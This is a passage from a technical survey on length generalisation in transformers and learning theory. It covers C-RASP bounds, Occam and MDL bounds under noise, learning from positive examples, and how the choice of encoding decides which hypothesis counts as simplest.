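The result depends on how a transformer rounds its numbers. The transformers that match C-RASP use a fixed number of bits outside attention, but inside attention the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the input length $n$. About $\log_2 n$ bits are enough to store a count up to $n$, so these transformers can compare two counts exactly on strings of any length. Yang and colleagues point out that the result extends to every class of transformers known to contain C-RASP, such as transformers that receive extra blank symbols to compute with.

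*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) had already used Hilbert's tenth problem to prove an undecidability result for transformers with neither positional information nor masking, the restriction that stops a position from attending to later ones. These transformers can test polynomial conditions on symbol counts, such as whether one count is the product of two others. Yang and colleagues need the blocks of $z$'s and $z'$'s because C-RASP can test only linear conditions. Their result is stronger because it applies to this weaker class.

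### Why the earlier two-layer bound still holds

Chen and colleagues' bound of $T^{O(K)}$ covers only two-layer programs without constant offsets. These programs cannot enforce a fixed limit on how deeply brackets can nest. Yang and colleagues prove this geometrically, by drawing strings as paths in a narrow band around a diagonal, but a pair of strings is also enough to show it.

Suppose at most 4 brackets may be open at once, where 1 opens a bracket and 0 closes one. Take two long strings that are identical up to a late point where three brackets are open. The first continues with 1010 and the second with 1100, and then both close the remaining brackets in the same way. The number of open brackets goes through 4, 3, 4, 3 in the first string and 4, 5, 4, 3 in the second, so only the second breaks the limit.

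Each head in the restricted class tests whether the proportion of 1s so far exceeds a fixed fraction. The two strings differ only in a late part, where the proportion is very close to one half in both, so a head with any other fraction gives the same answer for both. A head with fraction one half is on whenever at least one bracket is open, which is true throughout that part. Each head therefore gives the same output on both strings at every position, so the program must give them the same label.

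The multiplication strings need offsets for the same reason. The number of $y$'s may exceed the number of $y'$'s by one but not by two, and a single misplaced symbol must cause rejection, no matter how long the string is.

### Counting up to a threshold

Yang and colleagues also find a large fragment of C-RASP that does have a computable bound, called C-RASP$_+$, in which all constants are non-negative. A program in this fragment can compare a sum of counts with a fixed number but cannot subtract one count from another. It can therefore express "at least a thousand $a$'s", but not majority or the cancelling conditions in the multiplication strings.

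C-RASP$_+$ corresponds exactly to transformers that also round to a fixed precision inside attention. Suppose such a transformer keeps eight binary places and rounds down. If it attends equally to $i$ positions, each has weight $1/i$, which rounds to 0 when $i$ exceeds 256. The transformer can therefore count only up to a fixed limit. Yang and colleagues consider fixed precision a natural restriction because real hardware stores numbers with a fixed number of bits.

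For C-RASP$_+$, the length complexity is at most exponential in the size of the programs. The proof goes as follows:

1. Given two programs, form a third that accepts the strings on which they disagree.
2. Replace each condition on a sum with conditions on single counts. For example, "the $a$'s and $b$'s number at least two in total" becomes "at least two $a$'s, or at least one of each, or at least two $b$'s".
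3. Replace each single count with statements about order. "At least three $a$'s" becomes "there is an $a$, with an $a$ before it, and another $a$ before that".
4. Apply a theorem that Etessami, Vardi and Wilke published in 2002. If any string satisfies a formula built from such "before" statements, then one does whose length is polynomial in the size of the formula.

Steps 2 and 3 can make the program exponentially larger, because a threshold of a million takes only twenty bits to write but requires a million nested "before" statements. The distinguishing string is therefore at most exponentially long.

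Some programs need strings of this length. One example is the program that accepts exactly $n$ $a$'s, over an alphabet whose only symbol is $a$. Writing $n$ in binary takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, but the only string that distinguishes this program from one that rejects everything has length $n$.

The bound for the corresponding transformers is also exponential, in a polynomial of the bits of precision $p$, the width and the number of layers. A one-layer transformer can recognise "at least $2^p$ $a$'s", so strings of length $2^p$ may be necessary. For the same kind of transformer, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives bounds that also cover training on a random sample.

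Chen and colleagues' quadratic bound for one-layer programs is compatible with this, because the bound is quadratic in the largest constant $T$, and $T^2$ can be close to $2^{2b}$ when $T$ has $b$ bits. For full C-RASP, no change of measure would produce a computable bound.

### Bounds for approximate answers

Another way to get a bound is to require only approximately correct outputs. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study transformers that output numbers instead of accepting or rejecting. They ask how large $N$ must be to guarantee that if two transformers' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input up to length $N$, then they differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ on all inputs. This is an approximate version of length complexity.

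They simulate long inputs with short ones. Given a long string $x$, they construct a string $z$ of length at most $N$ on which each of the two transformers gives nearly the same output as on $x$. If the transformers nearly agree on $z$, they must nearly agree on $x$ too.

For one layer and $p$ bits of precision, a sufficient length is of the order of the larger of two terms:

$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta^7 \left(\frac{\tau L\, |\Sigma|^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

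Here $L$ measures the size of the weights, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet, $\Delta$ is the period of the positional information, and $\tau$ is how far back relative position can matter. Doubling the period multiplies the right-hand term by 128.

The left-hand term comes from the attention scores. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest non-zero gap between two scores that can occur in the same position's attention. In this model, for a string of length $n$, a position scoring $\gamma$ below the highest gets $n^{-\gamma}$ times the top position's weight. Once $n$ reaches $2^{p/\gamma}$, this ratio is at most $2^{-p}$ and rounds to 0. Attention is then a plain average over the top-scoring positions, and a short string can reproduce it by keeping the symbols there in nearly the same proportions. With eight bits, the required length is 256 if $\gamma = 1$ but more than four billion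 if $\gamma = 1/4$. Izzo and colleagues note that attention may start to behave like this at much shorter lengths, which would make the exponential term unnecessary.

They also bound the average error on random strings, but in this case the error on long strings may grow to order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This bound requires long and short strings to have similar statistics. If some symbols occurred only in strings beyond a certain length, no shorter training string could show how to treat them.

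For two layers, Izzo and colleagues assume unlimited precision and get a length that is exponential in the size of the first layer's weights. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' theorem. The results probably differ because Izzo and colleagues restrict the function that each layer applies at every position after attention. They require its non-linear part to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input. The size of the weights then limits the effect of small changes in what a layer receives.

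Exact comparisons of counts seem to need a function whose output can change abruptly. In a string of length $n$, two counts that differ by one have proportions that differ by only $1/n$, and the transformer must turn this difference into a yes or a no. Yang and colleagues observe that the three known ways to translate C-RASP into transformers all use a function that is not Lipschitz: a step function, rounding, or a form of normalisation. They conclude that Izzo and colleagues' model and C-RASP are probably not comparable.

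Izzo and colleagues also trained small transformers on three kinds of task. One-layer models had to compute a sine wave of the relative difference between two symbol counts, or the average of the symbols at every $p$-th position. Two-layer models had to predict the next symbol from what had followed earlier occurrences of the last few symbols (the context). On all three, the error grew with the length of the test strings and then levelled off. It levelled off at a lower value when the training strings were longer, and at a higher value for faster waves, larger $p$, larger alphabets and longer contexts.

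These trends match the theory, though they do not test its constants or exponents. In the averaging task, the trained models gave almost no attention to the irrelevant positions and divided it nearly equally among the relevant ones, as the one-layer proof assumes for long strings. The results also show that a model can be slightly wrong on long strings without getting worse as they get longer, a type of success that exact recovery does not capture.

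### How much the worst case matters

The theorem shows that any computable formula for the training length gives too small a value for some programs. It doesn't show how common these programs are. The proof uses programs that encode equations with enormous solutions, and nobody trains transformers on such problems.

There is evidence that ordinary tasks are much easier. In experiments on regular languages, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found that trained transformers reliably handled much longer strings if the language had a C-RASP program; otherwise, accuracy quickly collapsed beyond the training length. The training lengths needed for the C-RASP languages must therefore have been manageable. Henry and colleagues regard C-RASP as a good predictor of which tasks generalise but too broad a class for bounds on length. The threshold-counting class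 is too narrow, since transformers also generalise on majority and on brackets with limited nesting. Henry and colleagues leave open whether a natural class between the two has practical bounds.

Yang and colleagues see their theorem as one explanation for the failures observed in experiments. They cite transformers that generalise from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but get worse at still greater lengths, even though they are large enough to express the correct solution. They also cite Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, who found in 2021 that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Models trained on 30 digits did generalise to 60, while adding more data beyond a certain amount made little difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that a learner may need impractically long strings to find a solution that works at every length.

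This is a plausible explanation for complicated targets but not for simple ones. An automaton needs six states for brackets nested at most four deep, so if the hypotheses are automata, the minimum-complexity interpolator can recover that language from strings of at most ten symbols. Training strings of length 50 therefore contain enough information for the interpolator to succeed. If a transformer trained on them fails on a target this simple, either training chose the wrong function among those that fit, or the transformer did not fit the data. The theorem does show that no improvement in training can guarantee success on every C-RASP target at a training length computed in advance.

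## What if the data are a sample, or contain errors?

The exact guarantee for the minimum-complexity interpolator requires every string up to the cut-off, each with the right label. Real data sets usually contain only some of these strings, and some of their labels are wrong. One can still choose the simplest hypothesis that fits a sample, though finding it becomes a hard search problem. But other hypotheses no more complex than the target may also fit the sample, so the most one can usually guarantee is a low error rate.

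### The Occam bound

Blumer and colleagues showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a learner which finds a nearly simplest hypothesis that fits a random sample also predicts well. Suppose the $m$ training strings are independent draws from a fixed probability distribution, and all their labels are correct. Call a hypothesis bad if it mislabels more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of strings from that distribution. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If the learner chooses from a set $H$ of hypotheses, the probability that any bad one fits is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* uses this argument to show that

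$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough to keep the error at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The minimum-complexity interpolator never returns anything more complex than the target, so $H$ is the set of hypotheses with complexity at most $c$. Simplicity helps because there are few simple hypotheses, so it is unlikely that any bad one fits by luck. The theorem also covers learners that don't return the simplest hypothesis, as long as their output fits the data and its size grows more slowly than the sample, for example in proportion to $\sqrt m$ bits. A table that stores the whole sample doesn't qualify, because it needs at least one bit per example.

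For example, a 16-state automaton recognises the language "contains fifteen 1s in a row" by tracking the current run of 1s. Lang and colleagues estimate that there are about $1.7 \times 10^{31}$ automata with 16 states, a number whose natural logarithm is about 72. For an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, the bound gives about 7,650 strings. The guarantee of exact recovery requires all strings of up to 30 symbols, more than two billion in total.

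Now suppose we draw those 7,650 strings at random from all strings of up to 30 symbols. About one in 4,096 of these contains fifteen 1s in a row, so there is a 15% chance that the sample contains none. In that case every label is 0, and the rule returns the one-state automaton that rejects every string. This is consistent with the bound, since the automaton's error on random strings of up to 30 symbols is about 0.02%. But it mislabels almost every random string of a million symbols, because almost all of them contain fifteen 1s in a row.

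More samples would solve the problem here, but sometimes no number of samples is enough. The languages "length exactly 14" and "length leaves remainder 14 when divided by 16" both need 16 states and agree on every string of up to 29 symbols. If the training strings are all at most 29 symbols long, the rule may return the wrong language and still have zero error on the training distribution. The Occam bound applies only to test strings drawn from the same distribution as the training strings, so it does not guarantee generalisation to longer strings.

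### Transformers that cannot go back

In October 2026, Henry and colleagues proved a bound that covers both the number of training strings and their length. It applies to transformers that round every number to a fixed finite set $\mathbb{F}$, have no positional information, attend only to strictly earlier positions, and give an output at every position. The proof compares the target transformer, or "teacher", with the learned one, or "student".

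As such a transformer reads a string, it adds to the stored information that later positions can attend to and never removes any. Its behaviour can therefore be described by an automaton that never returns to a state it has left, although it may stay in the same state for many symbols. Henry and colleagues construct such an automaton for the teacher and student together. It moves permanently to a "disagree" state as soon as their outputs differ.

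For example, suppose the teacher outputs 1 once the string has begun with an $a$ and a $b$ has followed at some point. The student also waits for another $a$ after that $b$. Their joint automaton is:

| State | Next state on $a$ | Next state on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Begun with $a$ | Safe |
| Begun with $a$ | Begun with $a$ | Disagree |
| Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

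"Safe" means that both will output 0 forever. The automaton reaches "Disagree" in two moves, so the shortest string on which the outputs differ is $ab$.

In general, let $C$ be an upper bound on the number of moves between different states. If any string leads to "Disagree", we can delete every symbol that leaves the state unchanged and get one of at most $C$ symbols. Two transformers that agree on all strings up to length $C$ therefore agree on all strings. Henry and colleagues prove that $C$ can be the smaller of

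$$C_0 = r\left(L_s D_s |\mathbb{F}|^{d_s+1} + L_t D_t |\mathbb{F}|^{d_t+1}\right) + 1
\quad\text{and}\quad
C_1 = \binom{r L_s + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the width, and $d$ is the width per attention head. Subscripts indicate the student or the teacher. $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and $r$ is a constant that depends on $\mathbb{F}$. The bound $C_0$ is better for very deep transformers, and $C_1$ is better for very wide ones. With a two-symbol alphabet, $C_1$ grows only quadratically with the number of layers.

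These formulas predict how the required training length changes with the size of the transformers, but the lengths they give are too long to be usable. Henry and colleagues prove that any bound of this kind must grow at least linearly with $|\mathbb{F}|$, which is in the billions for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

### From short random strings to long ones

The automaton's structure also prevents a small error on short strings from becoming a large one on long strings. Write $s$ for the alphabet size $|\Sigma|$. Whenever the automaton can still move to another state, at least one symbol makes it do so, and a random symbol therefore does so with probability at least $1/s$. After $C$ moves, the outcome is settled, meaning that the outputs have already differed or never will. A random string of length $K$ is therefore settled with probability at least

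$$a_C(K) = \Pr\left[\text{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\right],$$

the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$.

Every 0 before the run is complete returns the automaton for "fifteen 1s in a row" to its start state, so it can go tens of thousands of symbols without reaching its final state. By contrast, an automaton for "at least fifteen 1s in total" never moves back, and 57% of random strings of length 30 take it to its final state.

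Once $K$ is large enough, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on random strings up to length $K$ guarantees an error below $3\varepsilon$ on random strings up to any greater length. For example, with two symbols, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, a training length of $K = 51$ is enough.

### Guess and check

We still need to know how many training strings the learner needs to reach a small error at the training length. Henry and colleagues analyse a learner called guess and check, which draws all the student's parameters at random, tests the result on the training data, and repeats until every label is right, so its output is a random choice among all parameter settings that fit the data. Guess and check is far too slow for real networks, but they use it as an imperfect model of gradient descent, which seems to favour solutions that occupy a large share of the parameter space.

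Guess and check has no explicit preference for simplicity. But if a small transformer can compute the target, a large one can usually do so in many ways, because many of its parameters can vary without affecting the output. Simple targets therefore come up more often. If random parameters compute the target with probability $p$, then $\log(1/p)$ takes the place of $\log |H|$ in the Occam bound. The required number of strings is

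$$N \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(B \log |\mathbb{F}| + 3 \log \frac{2}{\delta}\right), \qquad B = O\big(L_t D_t^2 + D_s D_t (L_s + L_t) + s D_s\big).$$

Henry and colleagues also cover learners that may return any student that fits the data, a group that includes the minimum-complexity interpolator. For these learners, the leading term of $B$ is $L_s D_s^2$, roughly the student's number of parameters. Suppose the teacher and student each have two layers, and the teacher has width 10 and the student width 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, the leading term is 40,000 for guess and check but two million for learners that may return any student that fits.

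Combining the two results gives a bound on the error at every length from $K$ upwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error} \le \frac{s}{s-1} \cdot \frac{B \log|\mathbb{F}| + 3\log(2/\delta)}{N \cdot a_C(K)}.$$

If $K$ is less than $C$, then $a_C(K)$ is 0 and there is no guarantee for any number of strings. At $K = C$, a random string is certain to be settled only if every one of its symbols moves the automaton on, which may have a probability of only $s^{-C}$. The learner may therefore need $s^C$ times as many strings as it would if all were settled. For two symbols and $C = 10$, the bound gives:

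| Training length $K$ | Strings settled, at least | Strings needed (relative) | Total symbols (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 1.9% | 52 | 622 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 89% | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 99.97% | 1.0 | 40 |

Increasing the length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings by a factor of about 600 and the total number of symbols by a factor of 300. Beyond a length of about 25, longer strings only increase the total number of symbols. In general, the best length is around $sC$. Henry and colleagues also construct targets and input distributions for which the error has a lower bound of the same form, with $N$ and the settled fraction multiplied together, so the trade-off is not just an artefact of the proof.

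The guaranteed chance of a move is lower if some attention heads can attend to only the last $W$ positions, because a move may then depend on a particular sequence of $WL+1$ symbols, where $L$ is the number of layers. With seven symbols, two layers and $W=1$, the chance falls from 1 in 7 per symbol to 1 in 343 per block of three symbols.

### Experiments on length and number

Henry and colleagues tested these predictions on transformers trained by gradient descent in 32-bit arithmetic. They used three kinds of task, each with a size $k$:

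- **Alternating blocks:** has the string, starting with an $a$, contained at least $k$ alternating blocks of $a$'s and $b$'s?
- **Alphabet:** have all $k$ symbols of the alphabet occurred?
- **Induction head:** which of the $k$ symbols have already followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol?

The alphabet task shows why short strings carry so little information. If the alphabet has 15 symbols, no string shorter than 15 can contain them all, and only about one in 335,000 random strings of length 15 does. About 80% of random strings of length 62 contain all 15 symbols.

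Larger tasks generally required longer training strings and more of them, as the theory predicts. The size of the trained transformer had a smaller and less regular effect. Extra width made little difference. Extra layers sometimes helped, but they substantially harmed length generalisation on the alphabet task.

To study the trade-off, Henry and colleagues varied the length and number of training strings and tested each model on strings five times as long. A test string counted as correct only if the model got every output right. They compared settings that used at most 8,000 training symbols for six alternating blocks, 10,000 for the 15-symbol alphabet and 20,000 for the induction task with seven symbols. In all three cases, the most accurate models had typically been trained on fewer, longer strings. The settings that reached 75% accuracy with the fewest symbols showed the same pattern.

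These results support the general form of the trade-off but not the exact bound. Henry and colleagues kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so some results may rest on a single run out of ten. Also, a loop-free automaton can describe the tasks, apart from the local memory in the induction task, and according to the theory these are the tasks where long strings should help.

### Wrong labels

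So far we have assumed that every label is correct. Sakakibara, in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*, points out that the classical Occam results depend strongly on this assumption. If a label is wrong, the target no longer fits the data, and a learner that must fit every example has to find a hypothesis that reproduces the mistake.

Errors can make the simplest hypothesis that fits the data much more complex than the target. Suppose the target is a ten-state automaton and the data contain all 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols, with 1% of the labels flipped at random. Specifying which labels are wrong takes about 42,000 bits. There are too few small automata to match so many possible patterns of errors, so the smallest one that fits will usually have about 3,000 states or more.

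Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, determine how much harm this does when the complexity measure is program length. Despite the title, their learner must fit every label, so it is the minimum-complexity interpolator applied to a sample. They suppose that each label is wrong with probability $L$, independently of the others, and that test examples come from the same distribution with the same noise. If a program can compute the true labels, the error of the shortest fitting program approaches

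$$2L(1-L)$$

as the sample grows. At $L = 10\%$ this is 18%, whereas the target itself would have an error of 10%. Measured against the true labels, the program is wrong 10% of the time.

A program consisting of the target plus a list of exceptions would label new strings almost perfectly, but it need not be the shortest program that fits the data, because listing the errors takes many bits. If there are 1,000 strings of 50 bits each and 100 of them have wrong labels, writing out the exceptions takes 5,000 bits.

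A shorter description uses a function that pseudo-randomly flips the target's label, with a 10% chance of a flip for each string. The probability that one such function flips exactly the right labels across all 1,000 strings is $0.1^{100} \times 0.9^{900}$, or about $2^{-469}$. In a family of somewhat more than $2^{469}$ functions, one will probably work, and specifying it takes only about 470 bits. Manoj and Srebro prove that a suitable family exists and that a short program can find it by exhaustive search, though the search takes impractically long.

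The chosen function doesn't record which strings were in the sample, so it also flips about 10% of labels on new strings. Its prediction disagrees with a noisy test label when only the function or only the noise flips the label, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$. Manoj and Srebro show that every program of about this length that fits the sample behaves the same way, because recording the errors takes nearly all its bits.

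If the errors can depend on the string, they prove an upper limit of $1 - 2^{-H(L)}$, where $H(L)$ is the number of bits needed per label to record errors at rate $L$. At $L = 10\%$ the limit is 28%. They leave open whether the shortest program can ever do worse than $2L(1-L)$. These results don't carry over directly to small neural networks, which cannot run such a search. But *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that the harm is also limited for the smallest network that fits noisy labels, and for networks found by guessing and checking.

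### Trading fit for simplicity

Minimum description length (MDL) does not require memorising the noise, since it allows wrong labels at a cost in bits. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, study a version that minimises

$$\lambda\, |h| + \log_2 \binom{m}{k},$$

where $|h|$ is the length of the hypothesis in bits and $k$ is the number of training labels it gets wrong. The second term is the number of bits needed to specify which $k$ of the $m$ labels these are. Standard MDL has $\lambda = 1$. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, fit takes priority over length, and the learner becomes the minimum-complexity interpolator.

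Zhu and Srebro calculate the worst error that the learner can approach as the sample grows, over all data distributions and all ways of assigning description lengths. If some hypothesis with a short description has an error of 10%, the results are:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Worst-case error with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Shrinks to 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 (standard MDL) | 28% |
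| Grows like $\sqrt m$ | 10% |
| Stays above $10m$ | 50% |

Standard MDL does not reach 10% because it can choose a worse hypothesis that fits the training labels by luck. Suppose that, besides the good hypothesis, there is an unlimited list of others that each mislabel 27% of strings, with independent mistakes. Each has probability $0.73^m$ of fitting all $m$ training labels. The learner can expect to find one that does among the first $1/0.73^m$ or so, and specifying its position on the list takes about $0.454m$ bits. Listing the exceptions to the good hypothesis takes more, $0.469m$ bits, so MDL chooses the lucky hypothesis, whose error on new strings is 27%.

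A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty on the lucky hypothesis too large for it to be chosen, because that penalty comes entirely from its description. But if $\lambda$ grows as fast as the sample, the learner may choose a slightly shorter hypothesis however badly it fits. Any $\lambda$ that grows without limit, but more slowly than $m/\log m$, avoids both problems.

The worst case depends on a particular kind of data. If each label is flipped independently with the same probability, standard MDL eventually reaches the lowest possible error for any given target, though no single sample size is enough for all targets. An interpolator's error can approach 100% under the worst complexity measure, but Manoj and Srebro's limit of 28% holds when complexity is measured by program length.

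### When the test data come from elsewhere

All these results on noise assume that test and training examples come from the same distribution. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Ge and colleagues consider models with numerical parameters $\beta$ and a measure of simplicity $R(\beta)$, such as the sum of the squared parameters. Even with unlimited data, several models may predict equally well on the training distribution but differ elsewhere. They assume that the true model $\beta^*$ is the simplest of these, and that the learner minimises the average training loss plus $\lambda R(\beta)$.

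In the easier case, every rival's $R$ exceeds the true model's by at least a fixed gap $\Delta$. The learner's extra loss over the true model on the new distribution then shrinks like $1/n$ for $n$ examples, apart from logarithmic factors. One part of the bound on this extra loss is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. The weight $\lambda$ falls roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. Because $\lambda$ is set relative to the average loss, this corresponds to the $\sqrt m$ weighting in Zhu and Srebro's rule.

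In the harder case, rivals can be almost as simple as the true model. Ge and colleagues then require rivals that are close in simplicity to be close in their parameters as well:

$$\|\beta - \beta^*\| \le \big(R(\beta) - R(\beta^*)\big)^\tau, \qquad \tau \ge 9.$$

The extra loss shrinks like $n^{-1+2/(3\tau)}$, which is about $n^{-0.93}$ for $\tau = 9$ and approaches $n^{-1}$ as $\tau$ increases. This condition excludes some harmless cases. For example, if the prediction is $(\beta^\top x)^2$, then $\beta^*$ and $-\beta^*$ are equally simple and make identical predictions, but are far apart. Ge and colleagues suggest treating such models as one, but leave the proof to future work.

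In a small experiment, Ge and colleagues trained a two-layer network to return its input, a point in three-dimensional space. The 400 training points lay near four corners of a cube: $(0,0,0)$, $(0,0,1)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$. The network also gave the right output near the other four corners. They then trained about 110 more networks to return the input near the first four corners, but trained nearly all of them to give different outputs near the other four, including 80 that learned randomly shifted outputs there. The networks that departed from the simple rule of returning the input consistently had larger weights.

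This is weak evidence for the assumption that the true model is the simplest. The altered networks had to learn a more complicated function from twice as many examples, so one would expect them to have larger weights. The true function was also about as simple as a function can be. For the languages in the first section's worked example, the assumption is false at cut-off 2, where "odd length" is simpler than the target and fits equally well. One can prove that the target is the simplest fitting hypothesis when the cut-off is above the length complexity, but may have to assume it when the cut-off is lower. More samples of the same lengths cannot test that assumption.

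### Only positive examples

Children learning a language mostly hear sentences that belong to it, and seldom get a list of those that don't. A learner that knows it has seen every member of a language up to length $N$ doesn't need such a list, because all other strings up to that length must have label 0. But if members may be missing, a string's absence doesn't prove that its label is 0.

If the data contain only positive examples, choosing the smallest automaton that fits them does not work. A one-state automaton that accepts every string fits any such data, and no automaton is smaller, so the rule returns it whatever the target is.

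MDL can avoid this if the examples are random draws from the target. Suppose they are strings of length 10 with an odd number of 1s. Each example takes 10 bits to encode under the hypothesis "all strings", but 9 under "an odd number of 1s", because only half as many strings are possible. The first hypothesis is one of 2 one-state automata and the second is one of 64 two-state automata, so the second takes about five bits more to describe. With more than five examples, the second gives the smaller total for hypothesis and data together.

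Gold's 1967 paper assumes only that every member of the target language eventually appears, not that examples are drawn at random. Gold proved that under this assumption, no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The regular languages and the context-free languages are both such classes.

A smaller class shows how the proof works. Suppose the possible targets are "all strings" and, for each number $k$, "at most $k$ 1s". An adversary presents strings without 1s until the learner guesses "at most zero 1s", then adds strings with a single 1 until it guesses "at most one 1", and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the next guess, it fails on that target. If it always makes the next guess, the adversary can arrange for every string to appear eventually. The target is then "all strings", and the learner never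 stops changing its answer.

In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success. Each language $L$ in the class must have a finite set of members, called a tell-tale, such that no other language in the class contains the whole tell-tale and is a proper subset of $L$. There must also be a program that lists the members of every tell-tale. In the adversary's class, "all strings" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of strings has some largest number of 1s, $k$, and "at most $k$ 1s" contains the whole set. In the class of languages "at least $k$ 1s", a single string with exactly $k$ 1s is a tell-tale, because every language in the class that contains it also contains all of "at least $k$ 1s".

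A limit on complexity also guarantees tell-tales, because only finitely many languages have automata of at most $c$ states. If $L$ is one of these languages, one can choose, for each of its proper subsets in the class, a string that is in $L$ but not in that subset. These strings form a tell-tale for $L$, and each needs at most $2c-2$ symbols.

When the condition holds, a learner can go through the hypotheses from simple to complex and return the first one that contains all the examples and whose tell-tale has appeared among them. Any earlier hypothesis that doesn't contain the whole target eventually fails to fit the examples. A hypothesis that contains the target and more never passes the tell-tale test. If it did, the target would contain that hypothesis's tell-tale while being a proper subset of the hypothesis, and the condition rules this out. This learner is the minimum-complexity interpolator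 with one additional test, which stops it from choosing "all strings" too soon.

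## Simplest according to which measure?

The optimality theorem holds for any complexity measure. But when the cut-off is below the length complexity, several languages no more complex than the target may fit the data, and how we write languages down determines which one the rule returns.

### Parity under two encodings

An automaton needs only two states to recognise parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s. By the $2c-2$ bound, the seven strings of length at most 2 are enough for the rule to find it. But Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that no C-RASP program recognises parity, even if programs may also use periodic information about positions and look a fixed distance back.

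For any given length, some C-RASP program matches parity on all strings up to that length, but no C-RASP program computes parity at every length. At cut-off 10, for example, "the number of 1s is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9" gives the right label for every string, but it fails on a string of eleven 1s. With C-RASP as the encoding system, the rule therefore returns a wrong program at every cut-off.

For other targets, counting an automaton's states is a worse measure. "Exactly one 1" agrees with parity on all strings up to length 2, but it needs three states and parity needs only two. If "exactly one 1" is the target and the cut-off is 2, a learner that picks the automaton with the fewest states returns parity and gets 111 wrong. A C-RASP learner cannot make this mistake, since no C-RASP program describes parity.

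Small changes to the encoding can also matter. Huang and colleagues show that the language of even-length strings of a's has a C-RASP program only if programs can use periodic position information.

### Any language can be the simplest

Take any encoding system $R$, with description length as the complexity measure, and any language $g$ that fits the training data. Let $q$ be a description of $g$. The empty description $\varepsilon$ is the only one of length 0. Define a new system $R'$ that swaps the meanings of these two descriptions and leaves the rest alone:

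$$R'(\varepsilon) = R(q), \qquad R'(q) = R(\varepsilon).$$

The new system describes the same languages as the old one, and its programs still halt. But $g$ now has complexity 0, so the rule returns $g$ at every cut-off where $g$ fits the data.

Suppose the target is parity, and let $g$ contain the strings of length up to 999 with an odd number of 1s and the longer strings with an even number. Under $R'$, the rule returns $g$ at every cut-off up to 999 and mislabels every string of length 1,000 or more. The optimality theorem still holds, because the length complexity at parity's level is now at least 1,000. At that cut-off the data rule out $g$, and the swap no longer causes errors.

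The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar puzzle in 1955. He defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue" only because our language has a short word for green. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies the puzzle to programs. After a run of zeros, the shortest program continues with zeros on a natural machine but switches to ones on a "gruesome" machine.

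### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

One might hope to avoid the choice of encoding by using a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is a universal machine, one that can run any program. For a language, we can use the length of the shortest program that labels every string correctly.

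By the invariance theorem, the choice of universal machine changes this number by at most a constant. If $V$ is another machine, some fixed string $v$ of instructions makes $U$ imitate $V$, so that $U(vp) = V(p)$ for every program $p$. Placing $v$ in front of the shortest program for $V$ gives

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + |v|.$$

The same argument works in the other direction with a different constant. Neither constant depends on $x$, so people commonly leave the machine out of the notation, as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) note.

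For small targets, the constant can decide the outcome. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable machines would give values differing by hundreds of bits. That hardly matters for the text of *War and Peace*, Kolmogorov's example. Suppose, however, that the constant is 200 bits in each direction. The theorem then guarantees that two languages keep their order only if their complexities differ by more than 400 bits. By Lang and colleagues' count of automata, 400 bits are enough to specify any automaton with up to about 49 states, so the theorem does not determine which of two such automata is simpler.

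The constant matters less in other kinds of learning. In the Occam bound for random samples, 200 more bits of complexity add $200 \ln 2$ to $\ln |H|$, which requires about 14,000 more examples for an error of 1%. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence one symbol at a time, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of mistakes only by a constant. But that learner sees the right answer after each prediction, while one that must generalise from length 10 to length 1,000 gets no corrections in between, so one wrong choice can lead to errors on every longer string.

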